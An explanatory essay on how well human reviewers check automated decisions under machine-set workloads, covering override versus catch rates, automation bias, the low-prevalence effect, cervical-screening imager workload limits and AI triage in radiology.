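# Human review of automated decisions under machine-set quotas

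## What human review is for, and how to tell whether it works

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a machine decides or suggests. Hospitals, insurers, welfare offices, online platforms and software companies all use it, and many call their systems safe or lawful because of it. Software now sets the pace of much of this work. Content moderators in India routinely receive about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which leaves 19 seconds for each item without breaks. An algorithm or a user has already flagged the item. The moderator has to work out what it means in context, often for a country on another continent, apply a long and confidential rulebook, and decide. The figure comes from interviews with 16 moderators, which Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas report in *To let content be or not be* (2025),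 so it describes those moderators' jobs and is not an estimate for the whole industry.

A "human in the loop" usually means a person who must review or approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term slightly more widely, as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately leave out effectiveness, because laws regularly put people in the loop without making sure that they can do the job. Someone who approves everything therefore still counts. A reviewer is the person who does the checking, whatever their job title. The reviewer's pace is machine-set when software calculates or enforces their speed, target or queue.

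Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for having a human reviewer. Correcting mistakes is the most obvious. A reviewer may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, to give reasons to the people affected, to carry the legal blame, to slow the process down or simply to preserve a job. A reviewer can serve some of these purposes without catching any errors, since a signature is enough to make them legally responsible. A quota defeats other purposes, because a reviewer who has to rush cannot slow the process down. But the claim that a system is safe because a person checks it depends on the reviewer correcting mistakes.

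Michigan's unemployment agency gives a rough idea of how much human correction can help. Its MIDAS software accused people of benefit fraud and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. That rate is still terrible, but diligent reviewers could have produced it. Suppose both sets of accusations started out 93% wrong and the reviewers confirmed every real fraud. Out of every 100 accusations, 7 would be correct. For those 7 to make up 56% of the accusations left after review, the reviewers must have rejected about 87 of the 93 false ones. Nobody knows whether the two sets started out alike. The arithmetic shows only that the quality of the final decisions depends on the machine as much as on the person, and that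 judging the person requires a separate measure.

### What the software controls

Software can govern a reviewer's work through the number of items, the time for each item and the answer it rewards. The quota is the number of items the employer expects in a given period, and handling time is the time per item. A quota of 1,500 items in eight hours allows an average of 19.2 seconds each, but a reviewer with no timer can spend 8 seconds on each of 1,300 easy items and still have about a minute and a half for each of the other 200. A timer on every item removes that freedom, and the hard cases lose the most time.

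Reviewers do not always use the freedom that way. Chatterjee watched moderators' screens and saw them pick the content they could assess quickly and leave complex cases waiting. Some software removes the choice. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for the German development agency on moderators and data workers, describes queues in which workers must finish and submit one task before they move to the next. Metrics for speed and accuracy can trigger a warning or removal from the job. People often still help allocate the work. At one firm, staff assigned the tasks and workers chose their projects. Software may also sort items by urgency or risk, which determines what a reviewer sees first and whether they see some items at all.

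Of these controls, the choice of which answers to reward is the least visible. Moderators must decide within seconds and keep their accuracy at 95% or above, according to Glasswings' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), which reprints an article by the researchers behind the Indian study. The effect of such a target depends on how accuracy is defined. Under agreement scoring, the employer rates reviewers by how often they match a machine, an auditor or other reviewers. If they are scored against the machine, every justified correction lowers their score. Even scoring against the correct answers is a weak test when the machine is accurate. If the machine is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything scores 97% and meets the 95% target.

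Screen design can also steer reviewers towards a particular answer. On some platforms in the Indian study, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, and moderators tended to remove posts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which requires that an overseer can notice a problem, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to do something about it. A reviewer who spots an error but lets it pass because the form takes too long has failed only at intervention.

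### Override rate and catch rate

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject. A very low rate suggests that reviewers approve the machine's output whether or not it is right. The UK's data protection regulator warned in 2019 that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

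Routine agreement with the machine proves nothing by itself. If the machine is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer also agrees with it 97% of the time. Over 1,500 items, the perfect reviewer overrides 45 and a reviewer who approves everything overrides none, so their agreement rates differ by only three percentage points. A plausible override rate doesn't prove much either. A reviewer who overrode 45 items at random would match the perfect reviewer's 3% rate but catch, on average, one or two real errors.

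A short formula shows where the information goes missing. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, H the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

An employer who knows only the override rate can't tell how many outputs were wrong, what share of the errors the reviewer caught, or how many good outputs the reviewer wrongly overrode. If the error rate p is 3%, an override rate of 3% fits both a reviewer who catches every error and overrides nothing else, and one who catches about a third of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the good outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against reading a high correction rate as a sign of good oversight. It recommends also examining the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend, and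 individual cases qualitatively.

H, the catch rate, is the share of the machine's actual errors that reviewers correct, and it is the number that matters for safety. F, the share of good outputs that reviewers spoil, measures the accompanying harm. Psychologists combine the two through signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. Sensitivity, written d′, equals z(H) − z(F), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal H and F, and so a d′ of zero. One who catches 90% of errors while spoiling 2% of good outputs has a d′ of about 3.3. The criterion, which equals −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the reviewer's general reluctance to object. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the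 same distinction between telling good machine advice from bad and being generally inclined to accept it. A change in the override rate could come from a change in either sensitivity or the criterion.

Testing whether review works requires items whose correct answers are known independently. One way to get them is for the employer to secretly add test items with known answers to the queue. Airports have long done this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how Threat Image Projection software inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Another way is to give a random sample of finished items to a second expert who sees neither the machine's answer nor the reviewer's. The sample has to include approved items, since those contain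 the errors that reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a third method for AI companies, which is to log every defect in AI-written work and whether it was found during review, after review or in production. This takes less work than planting test items, but it counts only the errors that somebody eventually notices.

Small samples make it hard to measure how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

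Reviewers' activity and confidence are poor substitutes for checking their decisions against known answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents writing code. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, so an activity log would have made them look diligent, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied widely.

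### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition by Mosier and co-authors, which describes it as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Reviewers make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors when they follow a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error when prescribers were given computer alerts. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. A mammography experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* found that experience reduces the bias but does not remove it, even among very experienced radiologists. Heavy workloads and time limits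 make the bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*.

Reviewers do not always favor the machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it does not show how often people overlook what a machine fails to flag. The result is still a good reason to measure F as well as H.

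People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and co-authors, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion, towards answering "nothing there", but no reliable change in sensitivity. People could still tell a target from a distractor, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed the same shift as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the published record may exaggerate the size.

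Some of that caution is rational. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the threshold that maximises expected value: the odds that an output is right, times the stakes of wrongly changing a good output, divided by the stakes of missing a bad one. If the machine is right 97% of the time and the stakes are equal, the threshold is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32, so the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 32 times likelier to turn up with a wrong output than with a right one. If missing a bad output matters 32 times as much as changing a good one, as it might with a cancer, the threshold drops to about 1, and a reviewer who has drifted into routine approval is far too reluctant to object.

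The criterion may not fully explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of them to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets. Whatever the cause, extra time may not solve the problem. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between searches with and without time limits, though tasks with deadlines often differ in other ways, and earlier attempts to make people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect.

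Most of these studies concern letters, bags and scans, so applying them to the review of machine decisions is an inference. If the inference holds, reviewers get worse at catching errors as the machine improves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, tie this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practised and aware its operator becomes. With a better machine, the reviewer contributes less, but fewer errors go undetected overall. On Wolfe's figures, reviewers would miss 35 errors in 1,000 items containing 500 errors, and 3 in 1,000 items containing 10.

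Planted items can instead improve detection. Becker and colleagues added 50 trials that always contained a target to 250 real trials with a target rate of 10%, which raised the overall rate to 25%. Participants then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. The gain depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. An employer who plants errors to measure the catch rate will therefore probably change it, and planted errors that are easy or unrepresentative will make the measured rate too high.

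The remaining cause is speed, which software controls most directly. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews a century of experiments and the model that now dominates the field. In this model, a person gathers evidence gradually and answers once it passes a threshold. Under time pressure, people lower the threshold, so they answer on less evidence and make more mistakes. Researchers often fit the results with a curve with three parameters: the minimum time below which answers are no better than chance, the rate at which accuracy then rises, and the maximum accuracy a person can reach with more time.

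Incentives move people along that curve. In a classic experiment by Fitts, participants in the speed condition lost half a point for a correct but slow answer and only a tenth of a point for a wrong but fast one. They sped up and made more errors, and the scoring had this effect even without spoken instructions. A workplace that penalises a missed quota more heavily than a missed error creates much the same incentive.

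### A worked example

How much harm a fast pace does depends on the shape of the curve. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that the machine errs on 5% of items and that a reviewer who spends t seconds on an item catches an error with probability

0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

A reviewer's catch rate rises with the time spent on each item, up to a ceiling of 90%, and most of the rise comes in roughly the first 40 seconds. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer who spends 19.2 seconds on each item gets through all 1,500, while one who spends a minute gets through 480. The faster reviewer catches 56% of the errors they see and the slower one catches 86%. But the faster reviewer sees 75 errors rather than 24, and so catches about 42, compared with about 21 for the slower one.

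Suppose a reviewer spends the first 15 seconds opening and reading the item. They can't find an error in that time, so t − 15 replaces t in the formula. This makes little difference to the slow reviewer, but it leaves the fast one only 4.2 seconds to find an error.

| Illustrative shift | Errors among the items reviewed | Caught if checking starts at once | Caught if the first 15 seconds go on opening and reading |
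|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 items at 19.2 seconds | 75 | 42 (56%) | 13 (17%) |
| 480 items at 60 seconds | 24 | 21 (86%) | 19 (81%) |

The ranking of the two shifts reverses between the columns, although the machine, the reviewer's skill and the length of the shift are the same in both. The two shifts tie when opening and reading an item takes a little over 12 seconds. Review becomes ineffective when the time allowed comes close to the minimum a person needs to see the evidence. Well above that minimum, going faster reduces accuracy on each item but may catch more errors overall because the reviewer handles more items. With 15 seconds of reading time, the reviewer would catch the most errors, about 23, by handling some 820 items at 35 seconds each, so the slowest pace is not the best here. Finding where a real job sits on such a curve requires measurement, and cervical screening, radiology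 and controlled experiments have each provided some of the data.

Counting errors caught per shift also makes the fast reviewer look better than they should, because it ignores what happens to the other 1,020 items. If those items take effect unchecked, about 51 errors go out with them. If they wait for a reviewer, as a true human in the loop requires, somebody has to accept the delay or pay for more staff. Reviewing all 1,500 items at a minute each takes 25 hours, just over three shifts. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that reviewers of AI-written work at the leading AI companies face a harsher version of this choice, in which the volume and speed of the output force them either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the review to more AI.

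A person affected by a decision needs to know how far to trust it once somebody has checked it. Without review, 5% of the decisions in the example are wrong. After the slow shift, which allows 15 seconds of reading time, about 1% of the approved items are wrong, assuming that the reviewer never makes a correct decision wrong. After the fast shift, the figure is 4.2%.

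## Cervical smear screening: computer-chosen fields and a legal limit on slides

Cervical screening provides some measurements that an invented shift cannot. US laboratories have had computer-guided review since 2003, and federal law caps how many slides one person may examine in a day. Some people in radiology oppose such a cap for their own field. In a Pap test, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, a laboratory puts them on a glass slide, and a cytotechnologist (technologist for short) searches the slide under a microscope for cancer or changes that may lead to it. Most slides are normal. Abnormal ones range from borderline changes through low-grade lesions, which often clear up without treatment, to high-grade lesions, which are more likely to become cancer.

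### How the imager divides the work

The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, based on the size and staining of the cell nuclei and how much of the cell each nucleus fills. The technologist looks at each field and, if all 22 look normal, may report the slide as negative without seeing the rest. If anything looks suspicious, they must examine the whole slide, which laboratories call a full manual review. A rival system, FocalPoint GS, selects 10 fields. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes a laboratory that also encouraged its technologists to glance outside the edges of the fields.

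That glance matters because the imager proposes no diagnosis and only chooses fields. Its typical error is to leave abnormal cells out of those fields, and a technologist who looks only at the fields cannot correct it. The technologist can also fail to recognise abnormal cells that the imager did show. According to Elsheikh (2015), most false negatives in the published studies happened this second way.

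In medical studies, "sensitivity" is the share of abnormal slides that a reader reports as abnormal. This is H in the earlier formula, not d′. "Specificity" is the share of normal slides that the reader reports as normal, or 1 − F.

### Where 200 slides a day came from

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. According to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, that reporting helped bring about the federal laboratory law of 1988, known as CLIA. Under CLIA, a technologist may examine at most 100 slides by hand in no less than eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. Gutierrez (2016), writing for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Cytology Workload Issues*, acknowledged that this limit is based on expert consensus. When the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003, it allowed 200 slides with the device.

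The higher figure came from the manufacturer's approval trial, which involved eight technologists at four laboratories. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) gives the FDA's account of the method. The laboratories recorded each technologist's slides and hours every day. The analysts dropped days with under four hours of screening, as well as a technologist's data if accuracy fell. They calculated hourly rates, took a value around the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks. Leaving out inaccurate work makes sense if the aim is to find the fastest accurate pace, but it also removes the cases that would show how speed affects accuracy.

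Tarik Elsheikh, who led the 2010 study, later chaired a workload task force for the American Society of Cytopathology. In presentation slides for the task force, Elsheikh shows how far the trial extrapolated from its data. Six of the eight technologists averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours of screening a day. The fastest averaged a rate of 230 slides a day, but this was extrapolated from 4.2 hours of work, enough time to screen about 121 slides at that speed. Technologists at the laboratory that came closest to a full day, at 7.8 hours, averaged 109 slides a day. Faison defends extrapolating to a full day as a way to set an upper limit, but says the result does not indicate everyday productivity.

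A pace of 200 slides a day allows 144 seconds per slide, but fixed tasks take up most of that. Elsheikh's presentation gives estimates of 48 seconds for handling and aligning a slide and 43 seconds for computer records. That leaves 53 seconds to view 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each, with no time for a full manual review. At 100 slides a day, 197 seconds would be left. Doubling the number of slides therefore cuts the viewing time per slide by almost three quarters, because the fixed tasks take just as long. The 15 seconds of reading time had a similar effect in the worked example.

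### Three technologists speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues studied how fast people could screen with the imager before their accuracy suffered. At PA Labs in Indianapolis, they freed three technologists, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, from all other duties for eight weeks. The technologists also stopped doing clerical checks, which normally took about a minute per slide.

For three weeks the technologists worked at their usual speed. For the next three, they worked as fast as they felt was safe. For the last two, each had a target about 15% above their average from the previous three weeks. The researchers stressed that this was an expectation and not a quota. Other technologists at the laboratory rescreened all 9,667 slides.

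| Elsheikh and colleagues' results | First phase, usual pace | Last phase, raised target |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| All abnormal findings | 10.4% | 8.3% (8.6% from the individual counts) |
| Borderline findings | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Low-grade lesions | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| High-grade lesions | 0.9% | 0.7% |
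| Known misses, relative to abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

Fewer full reviews explain only a small part of the time saved. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes, doing 5.1 fewer per 100 slides saves an average of 15 seconds per slide, but the technologists saved 78 seconds. Most of the rest must have come from looking at the fields more quickly and from other shortcuts.

The technologists described some of those shortcuts in interviews four days after the study ended. Elsheikh and colleagues had set no quota, but the three technologists set their own, and two used a timer to keep to it. They stopped looking outside the 22 fields, so they gave up the one routine step that could have shown that the imager had chosen the wrong fields. They raised their threshold for suspicion and ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. They stopped showing difficult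 cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty for thinking less about the patients, and all three said they could not keep up the pace routinely.

The numbers are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The combined table lists 300 abnormal findings among 3,107 slides in the last phase, which is 9.7%, but the table gives 8.3%. The counts for the individual technologists add up to 267, or 8.6%. If 267 is correct, the fall in the abnormal rate from 10.4% is still unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02, compared with the published value of below 0.001), but if 300 is correct, chance could easily explain it.

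The study was too small to show whether the outcomes that matter most to patients had changed. The technologists found 24 high-grade lesions in each of the two phases, and the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Known misses rose from 11 to 21, but this change was not significant either (p = 0.08). Because an earlier study had found that rescreening detects only about 30% of missed cases, Elsheikh and colleagues tripled both miss counts and then reported a significant difference. Tripling is a reasonable way to estimate the true number of misses, but it adds no information about whether the difference between 11 and 21 was due to chance.

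There were only three participants, and their results did not all change in the same way. One found more abnormalities at first, rising from 10.4% in the first phase to 12.1% in the second, then fell to 9.8%. All three went through the phases in the same order, so fatigue or a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the decline. They knew that colleagues would rescreen everything, which may have made them less careful.

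Some of the lost findings probably mattered little. Laboratories can test borderline samples for high-risk types of HPV, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancers. The share of borderline findings that tested positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Going by the published percentages, HPV-positive borderline findings fell only slightly, from 3.2% of all slides to 2.9%, while HPV-negative ones fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. The technologists seem to have applied a stricter threshold, since most of the findings they stopped reporting were doubtful. Elsheikh reads the same figures as a sign that they were undercalling abnormalities. Both can be true, since a stricter threshold excludes some real lesions along with the doubtful ones.

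A second experiment makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance. Levi and co-authors repeated the design at another laboratory, with three technologists using FocalPoint. According to Elsheikh's summary, their workload rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, full reviews fell from 38% to 19%, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The false-negative rate rose from 1% to 6.9%. This study kept the fixed order, so it has the same weakness.

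Renshaw and co-authors took a broader view and reviewed the studies that compared the ThinPrep imager with manual screening. As Elsheikh reports, they found three ranges of workload, counting every slide as one:

- Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy.
- Between 60 and 103, technologists using the imager consistently found more high-grade lesions than they did by hand.
- Above 103, that advantage disappeared.

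The top range means that fast technologists with an imager had used its benefit to work faster, not that they did worse than people working by hand. The laboratories compared also differed in more than pace. The evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and Elsheikh co-wrote both experiments and the review.

England's MAVARIC trial, which came from outside that group, compared automated with manual reading. Wilkins, Flaifel and Brandler report in *Automation* that productivity was 60–80% higher with automation, but sensitivity to the precancerous changes that usually need treatment was 0.92 times that of manual reading. The trial did not vary reading speed independently of the imager, so it cannot separate their effects.

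### What the legal limit counts

The federal rule makes 100 slides an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set each technologist's personal limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. The FDA repeated the ban on targets in a 2010 alert about imagers. But Elsheikh's 2015 article describes laboratories that encourage technologists to meet "productivity expectations". These usually count as legal because the laboratory sets them individually and requires no minimum. The technologists in Indianapolis had such an expectation and turned it into a quota.

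Supervisors judge performance partly by having someone re-examine 10% of the slides that a technologist reported as negative. This check covers approved items, but the sample is too small to detect a change like the one in Indianapolis. A 10% sample there would have found about one of the known misses in the first phase and two in the last.

The 2010 alert also changed the arithmetic. Until then, laboratories could count any slide on the imager once, whether or not it needed a full review. Faison explains that this was correct only if they fully reviewed no more slides than the trial had, which was 22%. From the 200-slide limit and the 4.8 minutes for a manual slide, the FDA worked out that looking at the fields takes about 1.35 minutes and doing both takes 6.15. If X slides get both and Y get the fields only, an eight-hour day has to satisfy

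6.15X + 1.35Y = 480 minutes

Faison points out that the same equation fits FocalPoint's trial, with its limit of 170 slides and 31% full reviews. This supports the weights but doesn't show that anyone can keep up the pace all day, because both trials extrapolated from shorter days.

The FDA then rounded the weights up to make them simpler and safer. A look at the fields counts as half a slide, a full manual review as one, and both together as one and a half, with a maximum of 100 a day. At the trial's 22% rate of full review, the limit is now about 139 actual slides a day instead of 200. Under the same weights, the technologists in the Indianapolis experiment usually reviewed the equivalent of 66 slides a day, and 83 at their fastest, so the pace at which they reported struggling was still well within the legal limit.

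The weights also give technologists a reason not to act on suspicion, because every full review they skip frees room for two more slides on which they look only at the fields. Extra credit for harder work is fair, and without it technologists would have even more reason to skip full reviews. But a laboratory cannot tell from a limit of this kind whether its technologists have stopped being suspicious.

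The American Society of Cytopathology's task force therefore recommended both a minimum share of full reviews and a maximum workload in 2011. Technologists should fully review at least 15% of imaged slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. The laboratory's average workload should not exceed 70 slides a day on the FDA's count, though an individual's may. That equals 100 actual slides if 20% are fully reviewed. Nobody should screen for more than seven hours a day. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a submission to a federal advisory committee, the independent consultant Gill (2012) agreed that almost any lower limit would help but said that adjusting the numbers alone would not be enough. At the same meeting, the cytology societies' consortium, CETC (2012), asked regulators to reassess the limits by their effect on sensitivity.

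The approval trials had never recorded how long each slide took, so the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 technologists. Gutierrez reported in 2016 that the median time for a full manual review corresponded to a workload close to the 100-slide limit. Using the 75th percentile instead, to reflect slower technologists, could have changed the limit. Gutierrez proposed that the imager calculate weights for each technologist and update them from the previous two to four weeks of work. If those weights followed speed alone, a technologist who began to rush would get a higher limit, although the proposal considered restricting the weights to a range taken from the study. Manufacturers' instructions from 2024 still use the fixed weights.

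Other countries set lower limits. Wilkins and colleagues list 32 slides a day in the UK, 25 to 50 in Italy, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. The spread suggests that regulators have no agreed evidence, though programmes also differ in which slides they send to a technologist. New York State's limit of 80 cervical slides a day has been stricter than the federal one, but a laboratory director can raise it to 96 for a technologist with documented accuracy. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed raising the general limit to 100 and removing that special approval. Laboratories would still have to set each technologist's limit based on performance.

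### AI systems and the half-slide rule

The newest systems replace the microscope with a screen. The FDA authorised Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System in January 2024, and the testing company Labcorp has agreed to use it in several US laboratories, according to CLP Magazine's *Artificial intelligence is transforming pap test screening*. Genius photographs the whole slide, and a neural network picks out cells and clusters and arranges them in a gallery of five rows of six images, with six more available in each row. The technologist must look at the whole gallery and can also move around the full image. If the diagnosis remains uncertain, they go back to the glass slide.

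US laboratories must follow the workload rule in Hologic's instructions for use, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024). Each case counts as half a slide, so the limit is 200 cases in no less than eight hours. A full review of the glass slide adds one slide to the count. The rule resembles the 2010 method but is looser in practice, because a suspicious case still counts as half a slide unless the technologist returns to the glass. The older imager requires a full manual review of every suspicious slide, which then counts as one and a half. A laboratory that used to review 22% of its slides in full could go from 139 slides a day to nearly 200 without breaking the limit.

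Hologic supports the limit with timings from 12 technologists, whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Their speed had almost no relation to their accuracy. The fastest reported 92.3% of abnormal cases as abnormal and 93.8% of normal cases as normal. The slowest reported 98.0% of abnormal cases as abnormal, but only 72.6% of normal cases as normal. The fastest scored slightly higher on d′, which combines both rates, at about 3.0 against 2.7.

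This comparison cannot show whether a quota does harm, because it is between naturally fast people and naturally slow ones, whereas the 2010 experiment made the same people speed up. A skilled technologist may be quick and accurate at their own pace and still get worse when hurried. The 12 participants were also not working on the study full-time, so it did not test a day of 200 cases.

Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024) reproduces the FDA's summary of the trial, which covered 1,994 slides at four laboratories. For high-grade lesions and cancer, sensitivity rose from 74.0% by hand to 81.5% with Genius, while specificity fell from 97.2% to 94.8%. But nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from one laboratory, where it rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. Across the other three, sensitivity was 80.1% by hand and 80.7% with Genius, and at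 one of them it fell by ten percentage points.

About 36% of the usable slides in this trial were abnormal, compared with 7.3% in the trial of the older imager. Because of the low-prevalence effect, technologists may catch a smaller share of abnormal slides in routine work. They also reviewed the same slides in each round, by hand first and with Genius last. The Genius round came at least two weeks after the previous one, but if they remembered any slides, that could have improved the Genius results a little.

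Measured review times suggest that 200 cases is far above a comfortable pace. In *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, technologists averaged 3.8 minutes per case on screen and 7.1 at the microscope. At 3.8 minutes per case, an eight-hour day without breaks leaves time for 126 cases.

The UK has not yet approved such systems for routine cervical screening, although Scotland has agreed in principle, provided that a validation study shows they are no less accurate. The Institute of Biomedical Science's position paper *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026) cites a model in which Genius cuts review and reporting time from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes per slide. The model assumes equal accuracy, so it doesn't test whether the faster process is less accurate. The institute wants laboratories to spend the saved time on complex cases, training and quality checks, rather than automatically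 treat it as a reason to cut posts.

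## Radiology: reading scans that AI has sorted

US law limits how many cervical slides a technologist may examine in a day, but it sets no such limit for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Software rarely gives them a quota either, though it usually influences the order in which they read scans. How many they read depends on the doctors who request scans, the employers who staff the department and the insurers or governments that pay. In some breast screening programmes, AI also determines how many people read each scan.

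### How triage reorders the queue

Triage software analyses scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones forward. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. It analyses CT scans that doctors ordered because they suspected a clot. If the software detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist a bright orange alert, with a preview image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and the radiologist sees a grey indicator.

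Moving one scan forward moves others back. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. Reading the last one first saves that patient 190 minutes but makes each of the other 19 patients wait ten minutes longer, so the total waiting time stays the same. This is worthwhile if the flagged patient has a dangerous clot and the others do not. But a patient whose clot the software missed waits longer than they would have without triage.

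The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a simulation in which triage cut the average reporting time for a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, though the longest waits could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. The improvement was smaller in real use at one hospital, where the average reporting time for scans that showed a pulmonary embolism fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

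To change the reading order, the alert also has to appear before the radiologist opens the scan. In the data that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected, in 99.7% of cases the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert appeared. The software could sort the queue, but in practice it worked mainly as a second opinion.

The pressure to read scans quickly comes mostly from sources other than AI. Issue Number One, a student newsroom at the City University of New York, reports that an ageing population needs more scans, and that emergency doctors order them as a shortcut or to protect themselves from lawsuits. Employers may also set targets for turnaround time, and radiologists who are paid per study earn less when they spend longer on each one. AI can add to the workload. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told the newsroom that he makes more decisions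 every day because of it.

### Five years with a clot detector

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists signed off at eight sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI at different times from August 2019 to July 2022. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases where it flagged a clot and 97% of cases where it found none.

The researchers conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative answers more readily than its positive ones. The percentages are a poor measure of trust, though, because about nine in ten of these scans show no clot, and radiologists and the AI easily agree on those. In 1.7% of all scans, radiologists rejected a clot that the AI had flagged, and in 1.6% they diagnosed one that it had not flagged, so the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common.

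In the first year they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year only 12%, after which the rate roughly stabilised. They may have learned from patients' later results that the flags were usually right. They may also have started checking less carefully, which would be automation bias. In either case, fear of liability could have pushed them towards agreement.

The override rate alone cannot separate learning from deference. The invented figures below assume that 10 of every 100 flags are wrong.

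| Illustrative 100 flags | Wrong flags rejected (of 10) | Right flags rejected (of 90) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 9 | 3 | 12% |
| Second year, if radiologists deferred | 4 | 8 | 12% |

The radiologists' catch rate stayed at 90% if they learned to stop rejecting good flags, but fell to 40% if they deferred to the AI. A hospital could find out which happened by having experts blindly reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year. It could also hide the AI's output on a random set of scans to test whether radiologists had become worse at finding clots unaided. The comparison should follow the same radiologists over time, because changes in staff, sites and the software's interface could also have contributed to the fall.

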